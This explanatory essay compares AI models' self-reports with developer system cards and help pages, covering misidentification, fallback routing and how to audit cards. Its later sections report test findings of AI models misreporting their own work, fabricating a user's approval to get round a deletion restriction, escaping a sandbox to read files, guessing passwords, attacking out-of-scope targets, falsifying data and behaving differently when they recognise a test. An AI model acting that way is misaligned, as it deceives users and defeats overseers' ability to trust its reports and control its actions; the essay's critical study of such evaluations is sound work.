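# When a model's account of its own limits differs from its developer's documentation

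## What models say about themselves and what developers publish

Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People often ask these products which model is answering, how recent its knowledge is, what it can do and where it tends to go wrong. A model's answer to such a question is its self-report. The company that built the model covers the same points in its documentation, which is everything it publishes about the model, including test reports, reference pages and help pages. The two often differ, and a user choosing a model or an auditor checking one has to decide which to believe.

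On 13 September 2026, a content creator called Husk posted a video in which he asked ChatGPT Voice, the spoken version of OpenAI's assistant, how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, reported that the assistant answered three (the correct answer is four), spelled the word out correctly, and kept answering three despite several corrections. It had also told Husk that its underlying model, GPT-6, was "pretty much" the smartest around. An OpenAI employee then replied to Husk that Voice still used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can delegate to more powerful models but had not done so in the video.

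OpenAI's publications mostly support the employee's account. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the launch announcement of 8 July, describes one model that listens and talks, and passes questions that need search or deeper reasoning to a second model in the background. At launch the second model was GPT-5.5, and OpenAI said it would keep replacing that model with newer ones. The 9 September entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced that Voice could now use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, the strongest GPT-6 model, for harder questions. The same entry still set the usage limits of most paid plans in hours of GPT-Live-1, and a day later OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) opened that model to outside programmers. So "GPT-6" was the wrong name for the model that miscounted, though it was about half right as a description of the product.

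The miscounting was not new either. *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Husk asked GPT-Live-1 the same question on its launch day and it answered "two". This is consistent with the employee's account but doesn't prove it, since other models miscount letters too.

It is less clear where GPT-Live-1 got the name "GPT-6". The model came out eight weeks before OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, so it is very unlikely to have learned in its original training that it ran on GPT-6. It may have got the name from instructions OpenAI placed before the conversation, from a later update, or from Husk himself. The employee's reply, as Landymore relates it, doesn't identify the source.

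### Where a self-description comes from

A language model has no built-in way to look up facts about itself. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, tells customers that a model lacks "any native ability" to query its own version. It compares asking a model for its version to asking it for today's weather, where the answer may be right, but only by chance. What a model says about itself has to come from its training or from text in the conversation, with one possible exception discussed at the end of this section.

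In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing. The collection includes plenty of writing about AI systems, but nearly all of that concerns systems that already existed when the developer collected it. Microsoft gives the example of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 with training data ending in September 2021. Microsoft expected it to name GPT-3 as OpenAI's latest model because its training data covered no later one. A model can therefore learn a good deal about its predecessors from pretraining, but very little about itself beyond whatever plans and rumours were in circulation.

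It also supplies examples of what AI assistants typically say. *Why Do LLMs Think They Are Human?* summarises the Persona Selection Model, a framework that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published in February 2026. In this framework, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If that is right, when the developer has not taught the assistant about some aspect of itself, it is likely to answer as another assistant would.

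In the later training, a developer can teach the model correct facts about itself, using examples of the answers the developer wants. These can include the model's name, its maker and, in general terms, its abilities. Microsoft mentions this kind of training, called fine-tuning, as one way to get a correct answer to "what model are you running?". Fine-tuning suits facts that don't change, but it cannot cover anything the developer decides or discovers after training ends, such as which product the model will be used in or how it did on its final tests.

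Developers use the system prompt to give a model facts that change. The system prompt is text that the developer, or an operator (a company building its own product on the model), places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It often states the model's name, today's date, the date the model's knowledge ends and the tools it can use, and the developer can change it quickly. In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a forum thread about a model from 2024, a poster writing for OpenAI confirmed that the company added a sentence giving GPT-4o mini's knowledge cutoff. The poster explained that without the sentence, the model lacked information about its cutoff and made more mistakes about the previous year.

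However, a model will repeat information from its system prompt whether or not it is correct. In *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, dmarkin reported that GPT-5.4 gave its cutoff as June 2024, cited its system prompt as the source, and declined to vouch for anything later. That prompt came from OpenAI's platform and was separate from anything dmarkin had written. OpenAI's reference page, *GPT-5.4*, lists the cutoff as 31 August 2025, fourteen months later. A second poster had got GPT-5.4 to produce news up to June 2025 without web search, which is consistent with the page's date but hard to reconcile with the prompt's.

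Retrieval is the remaining route for outside text. Many products let the model search the web or a company's files before answering. This is ordinarily the only way a model can read its own test report, and the facts it finds can be current. But they may also be about a sister model with a similar name, or come from a page that its publisher no longer updates.

One possible exception is privileged access, which is information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs would lack. A model that reported its internal states on that basis would be introspecting. Experiments are needed to establish how far current models can do this. Introspection might help a model report how sure it is of an answer, but a model could not use it to learn what name its developer chose for it or when its training data ended.

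Microsoft's statement that models "aren't able to answer questions about themselves" is a little too strong, since the same page recommends ways to supply the facts. A model that has its correct name in the system prompt will usually give that name. However, a user cannot tell from the answer alone whether it is based on the prompt or on old forum posts about ChatGPT.

### What developers publish

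The longest document is normally the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, known failures and safeguards. The developer's staff write it, sometimes with outside help. For example, Fortune (2025) reported that the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained findings by evaluators at Anthropic and two other research organisations.

OpenAI's short *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), for example, introduces the two voice models and describes their training data in general terms. It then compares their results with those of earlier voice models on difficult audio prompts, some recorded from consenting users and some synthetic. On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 and its predecessor 0.88, a drop that OpenAI reports as not statistically significant. The card then covers red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, and ends with OpenAI's judgement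 on whether the models reach its "High" risk level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. No test in the card involves spelling or counting, so a reader could not have used it to predict whether Voice could manage "seventeen".

In the card, OpenAI also notes that its scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the scores it published at their launch. A customer may be using a different snapshot, or saved version, of a model from the one the developer tested.

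A system card reports tests on a finished or nearly finished model, so developers write it after most of the training is over. GPT-5.4 has a stated knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March 2026, so the model cannot have learned its own final card from its training data. A developer could include early test results in a last round of training, but that would change the model, and the results would then need checking again. Later models' training data may well include the GPT-5.4 card, and they could recite its findings as if they described the later models.

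A technical reference page is much shorter. The developer writes it for programmers, publishes it around the time of release and later revises it in place. The page for GPT-5.4 lists the model's price, the kinds of input it accepts, its knowledge cutoff and how much text it can take in at once (1,050,000 tokens, which are small pieces of text). OpenAI refers customers who ask about cutoffs to its overview of these pages. Revisions can be incomplete. The GPT-5.4 page describes the model as "a more affordable model" at the top and "our frontier model" a few lines down, and the second phrase looks like a leftover from the launch.

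Help pages and release notes serve a similar purpose for ordinary users, and are often the only places where a developer says which model a product currently uses.

Some developers also publish system prompts. Anthropic has done so for its Claude apps since August 2024. The company's staff write these prompts and may change them at any time after release, so a published prompt is reliable only for its date. It also applies only to its own app, because a programmer who accesses the same model directly may be using a different prompt or none. Within those limits, a published prompt is useful to an auditor, who can compare the model's answer with the instructions it was given.

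### Four kinds of disagreement

In *Stealth Model Swap?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that GPT-5.5 gave June 2024 as its cutoff and, in a separate session without browsing, GPT-4o as the latest OpenAI model it could name. The user suspected that OpenAI had quietly substituted an older model, and doubted that two independent sessions could invent the same date. A reply suggested that the date came from the system prompt. This explanation is more convincing, because a fixed prompt gives the same answer in every session and dmarkin had found the same date in the platform's prompt for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 may not have had the same prompt, but agreement between sessions is not evidence of a swap, since a fixed prompt would also produce it.

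Sometimes the model is wrong. *Some models don’t identify with their official name* reports a quick survey of 102 models, 36 of which named a different model as themselves on at least one prompt. Because one such answer was enough to be counted, the figure does not mean that a third of models usually misidentify themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6, questioned in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. The other 66 models never named a different model, which is much better than Microsoft's comparison with the weather would suggest and probably reflects later training on this question.

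In other cases the document is wrong or out of date. The July GPT-Live card says that GPT-Live-1 will be the default voice model for paid users. By 9 September, OpenAI had moved users of Go, its cheapest paid plan, to the mini version. On 15 October it began replacing both models with GPT-Live-1.1 and a smaller companion. Anyone who checked Voice's self-report against the card in November would have been reading about an earlier model. Documents can also contradict each other. One of Microsoft's *4,459 questions with Azure OpenAI Service tags* came from a customer who had found conflicting information on the Azure and OpenAI websites about GPT-5.2's knowledge cutoff and wanted to know the right one.

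A disagreement may also arise because one word has two meanings. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways*, wrote on 23 September that Voice "can now be powered by" the three GPT-6 models. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, describes the current version as "powered by GPT-Live-1.1". Both statements can be true, because Hall's phrase fits the models that work in the background and OpenAI's fits the model that talks. "Cutoff" causes more confusion of this kind, because it may mean the date of the latest training material or an earlier date up to which the developer considers the model's knowledge dependable.

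Lastly, the two accounts may be about different systems. OpenAI ran the evaluations in the GPT-Live card with delegation switched on, to match normal use, whereas its risk judgement in the same card concerns the voice models working alone. Husk's exchange took place without delegation, so the evaluation scores are for a fuller system than the one that answered him. The same mismatch can occur when a product passes a request to another model, either because a safeguard has triggered (a fallback) or because the user has reached a limit. OpenAI announced a model for the latter case, GPT-5.3 Instant Mini, in the April entries of its *ChatGPT release notes*. It takes over when a user reaches the limit for GPT-5.3 Instant, and it does not appear in the model menu.

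## Establishing which model is answering

A model's self-report and its developer's documentation can only be compared if both concern the same system. An auditor should therefore first write down exactly what answered, then check that the developer tested the same thing. A product name is not enough to identify the system, as ChatGPT Voice showed. The record below covers most cases.

| Item | What to write down |
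|---|---|
| Product and route | The app, or the API and the company hosting the model |
| Model string | The exact identifier in the request and, separately, the one in the response |
| Snapshot | The dated version, if the developer gives one |
| Reasoning setting | Whether thinking was on, and at what level of effort |
| System prompt | The full text, or "none", or "not visible" |
| Tools | Web search, code execution, access to files |
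| Date | Day and time of the conversation |
| Fallback | Any notice, refusal code or log event, and the model that took over |
| Document | Title, date of the latest revision, and the version of the model that the developer tested |

The model string is the identifier that a program sends to an API (the interface through which other software uses a model) to request a particular model. A model's developer sometimes points the same string at a newer version, so a string that includes a date is better evidence of which model is answering.

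The reasoning setting controls whether the model works through a problem in writing, usually called thinking, before it answers. It is easy to get wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 corrects an error in earlier cards. The security firm Gray Swan had labelled some runs "without thinking" when the models had been thinking, because Anthropic's API had started turning thinking on whenever a request omitted the setting. Setting it explicitly is safer than relying on the default.

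The entry for the document needs the same care, because a single card can describe several systems. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share a card, have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and differ only in their safeguards. Fable is the public version, with stricter limits on biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to vetted users. Most tests in the card used the final snapshot of one or the other, but an analysis of the model's internal activity used an early snapshot, and some tests used a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. In a table on election questions, one score in the Mythos 5.1 row comes from Fable 5.1, according to a note under the table. Anthropic has mixed up the names itself, and two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures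 in three sections.

### Asking the model for its name

In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models, "Which AI model do you think you ..." The questions were sent without a system prompt through OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. The models could give several guesses, each with a probability weight. They named the right family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but could not identify their tier (Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, in Claude's case) or version (Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, for example).

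Letting the models guess more than once makes this result more convincing. A model limited to one name might choose the wrong one despite having a fair idea of the right one, but here it could have given the right name some weight as well. However, Variengien did not require the weights to add up to one, so they are hard to read as ordinary probabilities. Variengien also describes the results as quick ones, and they apply only to models without a system prompt, whereas a normal chat app supplies the model's name in that prompt.

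Variengien then gave the models free access to the web and to coding tools, which they could use to test their own abilities. Their views of themselves barely changed, and most of the change came when a model found its knowledge cutoff and assumed it had been released after that date. This reasoning is sound, but it only rules out older models. It cannot distinguish between models with the same cutoff, such as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which both have a cutoff of June 2026. No test of knowledge or skill could tell those two apart, because their weights are the same.

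Coding tests might at least have distinguished a small model from a large one, since developers publish scores for both. Variengien suggests that the models' self-descriptions come more from text about earlier AI systems than from their own behaviour, which would also fit a second finding that recent models underestimate their abilities. In a transcript published by Opper, an AI vendor, GPT-5.1 showed the same pattern when it described itself as "an OpenAI GPT-4.1-family model", naming the right company but an older version.

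### Models that name another company

Models sometimes get even their family wrong. In a sweep of 190 models without system prompts, about 60% gave another model's name at least once, compared with about a third in the smaller survey described earlier. Much of the difference probably comes from asking more questions. Each model was asked eight short questions in eight languages, five times each, for a total of 320 answers. A model that misnames itself once in 300 answers has about a two-in-three chance of doing so at least once in 320. The median model gave a wrong name in less than 1% of its answers, but the rate over all answers was about 8%, so a minority of models must account for most of the errors.

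Other companies' models probably learned to introduce themselves as OpenAI's because so much online text after ChatGPT's release presented it as the typical AI assistant. Another common explanation is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of another company's model. Distillation could explain why the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot almost always answered "Claude" when they misidentified themselves, but they could also have picked up Claude's way of introducing itself from conversations that users had posted online.

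When Claude calls itself Qwen or DeepSeek, which are Chinese models, the language of the question is a more likely cause than distillation. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only when the question was in Chinese, and Chinese text about AI assistants is more often about Chinese ones. Other models seem to have no settled identity. Perceptron Mk1, for example, gave a wrong name 88% of the time and used more than a dozen different names.

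An open question is better than a leading one, because many models answered yes to "Are you Qwen?". It also helps if the auditor asks several times and in more than one language. The answer can also depend on the hosting company. Opus 4.8 misnamed itself significantly more often through Google's Vertex service than through Anthropic's own API, so the record includes the route.

### When a different model answers

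In the cases so far, users got the model they had requested, and only its name was in doubt. Some products select the model for the user. The programmer Simon Willison describes the "router" in ChatGPT, which automatically picked a model for users of GPT-5. Such a user may correctly report having used GPT-5 and still not know which model wrote a particular answer.

Fallback in Claude Fable 5 has a similar effect. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as the public version of Mythos 5, with the same underlying model. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. According to Anthropic, when a classifier triggers, the web, desktop and mobile apps pass the request to the most recent Opus model, then Opus 4.8, and notify the user. The API blocks the request by default and returns a category for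 the refusal. Programmers can choose automatic fallback instead, and the response then records the switch. Some other Claude interfaces always fall back and record this as a session event.

This can easily distort a self-report. Suppose a user discusses a security problem with Fable 5 and then asks what the model is bad at. If the classifier triggers on that turn, Opus 4.8 will answer. Whether it gives its own name may depend on whether the system prompt changed along with the model. One early user complained that they couldn't ask Fable 5 about its own system card because Opus 4.8 answered instead. This is not surprising, since the card discusses biological weapons and hacking at length, but a user could mistake an older model's reading of the card for Fable 5's account of itself.

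How often fallback occurs depends heavily on the subject. At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. But in one coding test of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 had served 95% of the requests that received a valid response. The test was part of a security evaluation, so it is weak evidence about ordinary programming. Still, the score in the table's Fable 5.1 row is mainly a score for Opus 4.8, and readers can learn this only from the text below the table.

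Fallback also affects behavioural results. When Anthropic ran its automated behavioural audit with the safeguards switched on, Fable 5.1 scored as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1, even though the two have identical weights. The models that took over answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

### How independent testers scored Fable 5

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how several outside evaluators established which model's answers they were scoring. Those using the API could either count a refusal as a failure or retry the question on Opus 4.8. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched models automatically but recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer, so evaluators using it had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task.

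Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, counted fallback answers in Fable 5's score on its overall index. Opus 4.8 had answered roughly 8% of the tasks in Fable 5's place, and the combined score of 64.9 ranked Fable 5 first.

Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one with fallback and one with refusals counted as failures. On its overall index, the scores were nearly the same, at 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% without. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second with fallback, at 93.18%, and 94th without it, at 55.56%. Vals AI also found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity, which barely showed in the overall average.

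Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated the tasks that Fable 5 did alone from those in which Opus 4.8 had a part. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, close to the 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and well above the 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Across all tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%.

All of these scores are legitimate, but they suit different readers. The blended score is closest to what someone using Anthropic's apps would get. The score that counts refusals as failures suits a programmer who leaves the API on its default setting. An auditor checking Fable 5's statements about its abilities needs the score from tasks the model did alone, although these leave out the subjects in which the classifiers trigger most. Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time, so any score that includes their effects needs a date.

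### The safeguard that users could not see

The original Fable 5 card described one more safeguard, for requests that could speed up the development of frontier language models, such as work on pretraining pipelines, large-scale training infrastructure or the design of AI chips. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a newsletter post from launch day, quotes Anthropic's statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

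The card named three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors are numbers that a developer adds to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour in some direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra or selected weights and leaves the rest unchanged.

The newsletter's writer, who builds models professionally, accepted the visible safeguards but called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned". The writer also asked why Anthropic did not simply use a classifier to downgrade such requests. Anthropic made a similar change on 11 June, two days after the launch. According to the card's list of changes, the safeguard now triggered a fallback to an Opus model, and Anthropic had rewritten the description to match. A copy of the card saved on 9 June therefore describes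 the old safeguard but has the same title and cover date as the revised version.

If the hidden limit was applied by modifying the prompt, Fable 5 might have been able to tell a user about it, because the altered text would have been in its context. But it could have mistaken that text for part of the user's request, or been instructed not to mention it.

Steering is harder for a model to report because it leaves nothing in the conversation to read. The model would have to notice a change in its own internal activity. Researchers have tested something close to this by inserting a concept into a model's activity and asking whether it detects anything. Shiller repeated such experiments on a wide range of models in *LLM Introspection* (2026) and found the results "fairly messy". Other factors could explain much of the models' apparent success, though Shiller could not settle the question for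 the most capable models, which outsiders cannot examine in this way. Even a model that noticed a disturbance would have to work out that it was a deliberate limit on AI research. Fine-tuning is similarly hard to detect because the altered model would have no copy of its earlier self for comparison.

The safeguard targeted particular requests, so it would probably have been inactive when a user opened a new conversation and asked Fable 5 whether it had any hidden limits. The model could then have answered "no" in good faith. For those two days, the card was the only dependable source on this limit. A user could have looked for a drop in performance, but measuring it properly would have required an unrestricted copy of the same model, which only Anthropic and a few trusted partners could access.

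## How far to rely on the developer's documentation

Fable 5's hidden safeguard was a case in which the system card was a better source than the model. Yet Anthropic revised that card twice within sixteen days of publishing it, partly to fix mistakes. A card contains many separate claims, and some have much stronger support than others. For any claim that matters, a reader should ask six questions:

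- What exactly did the developer measure?
- Which model, and which snapshot of it, did the developer test?
- Which safeguards, system prompt and tools did the test include?
- How many trials does the result come from?
- Who ran the test, and who or what graded it?
- Has the developer corrected or replaced the result since?

The answers are often not next to the number but elsewhere, such as at the start of a chapter or below a chart. OpenAI explains near the beginning of its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that it generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting of the same model that uses extra parallel computation on each answer. OpenAI tested Pro separately only where it thought the setting could affect the risks or the safeguards needed. A Pro customer who turned straight to the results could easily mistake a GPT-5.5 score for a Pro one.

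### Working through one honesty figure

In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 a rate of 0.18% for "lying about its own work". The figure supports a narrower claim than the one a reader might draw from it, that the model misreports its work on about one task in 550.

The figure comes from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. An automated classifier flagged attempts in which the model's final account of its work contradicted what it had done. Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, which keeps false alarms rare but means it will miss subtler misreporting. The figure is therefore closer to a minimum than to a best guess, and Anthropic does not estimate how much misreporting the classifier misses.

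Most of the card's tests used a final snapshot, but these episodes must have come from a series of unfinished versions, because the model was still changing during training. The episodes also involve only that model, whereas a Fable 5.1 user sometimes gets an answer from an Opus model through fallback.

Anthropic plots a margin of error for the 0.18% figure but does not give the number of episodes. More importantly, it specifies that the figure covers only training tasks that the earliest models in the comparison had also attempted. On those tasks, the rate was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and between 0.16% and 0.30% for more recent models. Using the same tasks makes the comparison fairer but leaves out newer tasks. The results are good evidence that recent Claude models plainly misreport their work less often than Opus 4.6 did, but weak evidence for ranking the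 recent models against each other.

Anthropic ran the measurement itself, and a single AI model, apparently Claude Opus 4.8, judged every episode. A Claude judge might go easy on another Claude model. Anthropic tested for this bias by having a model grade the same transcript twice, once presented as Claude's work and once as another company's. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias towards Claude, and its bias was only 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. Opus 4.8 was released between those two, so favouritism is probably not a serious problem here.

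The card of 1 September has no changelog listing corrections. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page now describes a newer model that has its own card, so the figure is about a previous version.

Other honesty results in the same card look quite different. On MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure, Mythos 5.1 did worse over 904 prompts than other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It was more willing to assert things it had recognised as false, such as that the moon landing was a hoax, when a system prompt asked for them and it judged the harm to be low. In coding tasks where the solution had been left in the files by mistake, it used the solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Yet in Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, a large set of simulated conversations, it scored as somewhat more honest than earlier models. These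 results are compatible because they measure different behaviours, but quoting only the 0.18% would make the model sound far more candid than quoting only the 70.1%.

Comparing companies is even harder. The equivalent test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts false reports of finished work, such as when the model claims to have run checks it never ran. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions its products use to discourage it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra. That ratio helps compare the two OpenAI models, but neither model's rate is comparable to Anthropic's 0.18%.

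### What only the developer can know

Much of what a card adds to a self-report is about frequency. A model answering a user can see only that conversation, not the thousands of others its copies are working on, so even a completely honest model could not work out by reflection how often it misbehaves. OpenAI took 54,218 conversations from its staff's past coding work, removed the last turn of each, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol write new endings. A monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's endings (about one in 1,600) and 73 of Sol's.

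The developer also has records of training. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some tasks gave the model a login screen but no password, and so rewarded it for guessing common ones. The company then built a separate test with login screens, and every production Claude model it tested looked for credentials in every run. About half of Anthropic's computer-use training environments encouraged such shortcuts or left room for them, and the company has removed those from future training runs for now. If asked, Mythos 5.1 might admit that it would guess a password, but it could not look up which tasks had taught it to do so.

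Monitoring after release is another source, although in this card it covers only use within Anthropic. In one case, Fable 5.1 needed the user's explicit approval before a deletion and supplied a quotation the user had never written. Anthropic found this and similar ways of getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. Fable 5.1 would ordinarily have no memory of the incident in a new conversation.

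On all these points, a reader should give the card far more weight than the model's answer. But the card's reliability depends on how well the developer tested the model and how accurately it reported those tests.

### Errors and corrections

Most entries in the Fable 5 card's changelog are minor. One, for example, corrects the effort setting Anthropic had listed for the model's best result on Vending-Bench, which tests how well a model runs a simulated business. Two corrections from 25 June 2026 are more instructive.

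The executive summary had described alignment risk, the risk of harm from the model acting against its developer's intentions, as "low". The full assessment later in the card described it as "very low", and Anthropic changed the summary to match. The error overstated Anthropic's estimate of the risk, so it is hard to see a motive for it, but it could still have misled readers. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Anyone who compared an uncorrected copy of the June summary with the September card would have found "low" in both and missed the change. They could have found the discrepancy by checking Anthropic's July card for Opus 5, which gives Fable 5's risk as "very low".

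The other correction concerned BenchCAD, one of the card's tests of work with images. Anthropic had described a change to the grading that it had not yet made when it ran the published tests. Anyone who tried to reproduce the scores from the original description would have graded the answers differently, and might have blamed the model for any difference in scores.

Some corrections appear only in a later card. One concerned Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. Gray Swan had mislabelled some runs as "without thinking". With correct settings, attacks on Opus 5 in computer-use tasks succeeded 0.18% of the time with thinking and 3.57% without. The earlier labels therefore hid a difference that matters to anyone who turns thinking off to save time or money.

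A changelog may also omit the size of a correction. On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, which tests health advice, because it had run the tests with the wrong configuration. The card now gives a score of 64.7 on the version for clinicians, but neither the changelog nor the note above the table gives the old score, so a reader can find it only in a saved copy of the earlier card.

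An auditor should keep a dated copy of any card they rely on, and check the developer's later documents before quoting it. This can take some searching with OpenAI, whose *Deployment safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Terra under an addendum to the Astra card and has separate October updates for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

### What the developer's own tests miss

Corrections address a developer's errors about its tests, but behaviour that the tests never revealed is a more serious problem. Anthropic acknowledges in the Fable 5.1 card that outside evaluators, rather than its own tests, had caught several recent incidents.

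One incident occurred while an outside partner was testing Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The model could send code to a compiler outside the sandbox, and in one of thousands of trials it used a flaw in this setup to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity because the model had not hidden its actions or changed anything outside the test. That rating seems reasonable, but Fable 5 had done the same thing earlier, and the partner discovered this only when it went back and searched its older records.

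Anthropic's main internal check is the automated audit, in which one AI model puts another through about 4,100 simulated sessions and a third scores the results. The audit has limited coverage of very long tasks, several agents working together and languages other than English. It also has limited coverage of tasks that are impossible without breaking out of a sandbox, which models given such tasks sometimes try to do. A low score from this audit is therefore poor evidence about, for example, a team of agents working in Korean for two days.

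The Astra card contains a similar contrast. OpenAI planted a tempting target outside the scope of some very hard hacking exercises, and Astra never attacked it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The actions included attempts to get harmful code into open-source software. Other AI models simulated all the tools, so nothing real was at risk. OpenAI warns that its own result provides limited evidence about other tasks, and the institute's result is a good reason to take that warning seriously.

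### When only the interpretation changes

A developer may also change its account of what a result means. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September and revised its alignment section six days later. The revision clarified which tests OpenAI had built after training ended, and how the test with the planted target related to the Hugging Face incident, in which earlier OpenAI models had seriously misbehaved while working on hard hacking problems. These details affect how far a good score can be relied on, because a model that has practised on something close to the test may have learned only how to pass it.

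OpenAI also expanded the card's limitations to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. In a section on models that reason about how they will be graded, it explained more prominently that it could count only the reasoning a model puts into words. To reduce confusion, it also removed an earlier chart comparing metrics. On 22 September it added a note that it had updated some of the alignment tests, with Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. The card therefore contains two sets of results for those tests.

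OpenAI's list of the 9 September changes includes no corrected numbers, so a reader who checked only the figures would have missed that the case for Astra's good behaviour had become more cautious.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), still dated 3 September, reproduces the card's opening summary, including the claim that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But it omits the summary's last sentence, which refers readers to the limitations that evaluation awareness introduces. Journalists and customers are more likely to read the overview than the card.

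### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, its card will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use. The card can also make a model look less safe than it is, because a model that thinks its environment isn't real may be careless in ways it would otherwise avoid. The UK institute faced this problem with Astra, which often reasoned that the hacking exercise might be a simulation. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the exercise was simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. The institute is running further experiments on this.

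Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also examined a near-final version of Astra. At a reasoning setting called "xhigh", Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that because Astra was so often aware of being evaluated, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. Apollo could not check whether Sol had been less aware of being evaluated, because it had no access to Sol's reasoning.

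Developers can make models less likely to notice that they are being tested by making tests more realistic. Realism was one advantage of OpenAI's simulation with real coding tasks, where Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate had been 0.76% in the original work, which a mixture of models had done. OpenAI then left out every task on which either model had shown awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on the full set. So awareness that the models put into words does not explain why Astra had fewer serious flags.

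A model's awareness of being tested is harder to exclude when the model doesn't mention it. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language on an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1. In one simulated conversation, the model behaved well while supporting a user who had become heavily dependent on it. Neither the prompts nor its replies mentioned grading, but the translations described the conversation as a graded exercise. Such translations are indirect evidence, and good behaviour in a test may still carry over to real use. But the translations suggest that filtering out cases where a model says it is being tested will leave some of the problem.

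A capability score could also understate what a model can do. OpenAI reported limits on its ability to detect deliberate underperformance by Astra.

A low rate of misbehaviour in a developer's card describes how the model behaved under test conditions. It is still better evidence than the model's own assurance, which the model may also give while believing it is being tested.

### The developer's interest in the result

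The company that writes a card also sells the model. It designs most of the tests, controls how long outsiders can run theirs, and chooses which results go into the summary. Anthropic, for example, ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself.

A developer can give a favourable impression without publishing anything false. OpenAI's seven-point summary of the Astra card mostly compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra usually does better, including at staying within its authorised scope. The summary does not mention that the UK institute, an outside tester, saw Astra go well beyond that scope in 12% of runs of one exercise. That finding appears much further down the card.

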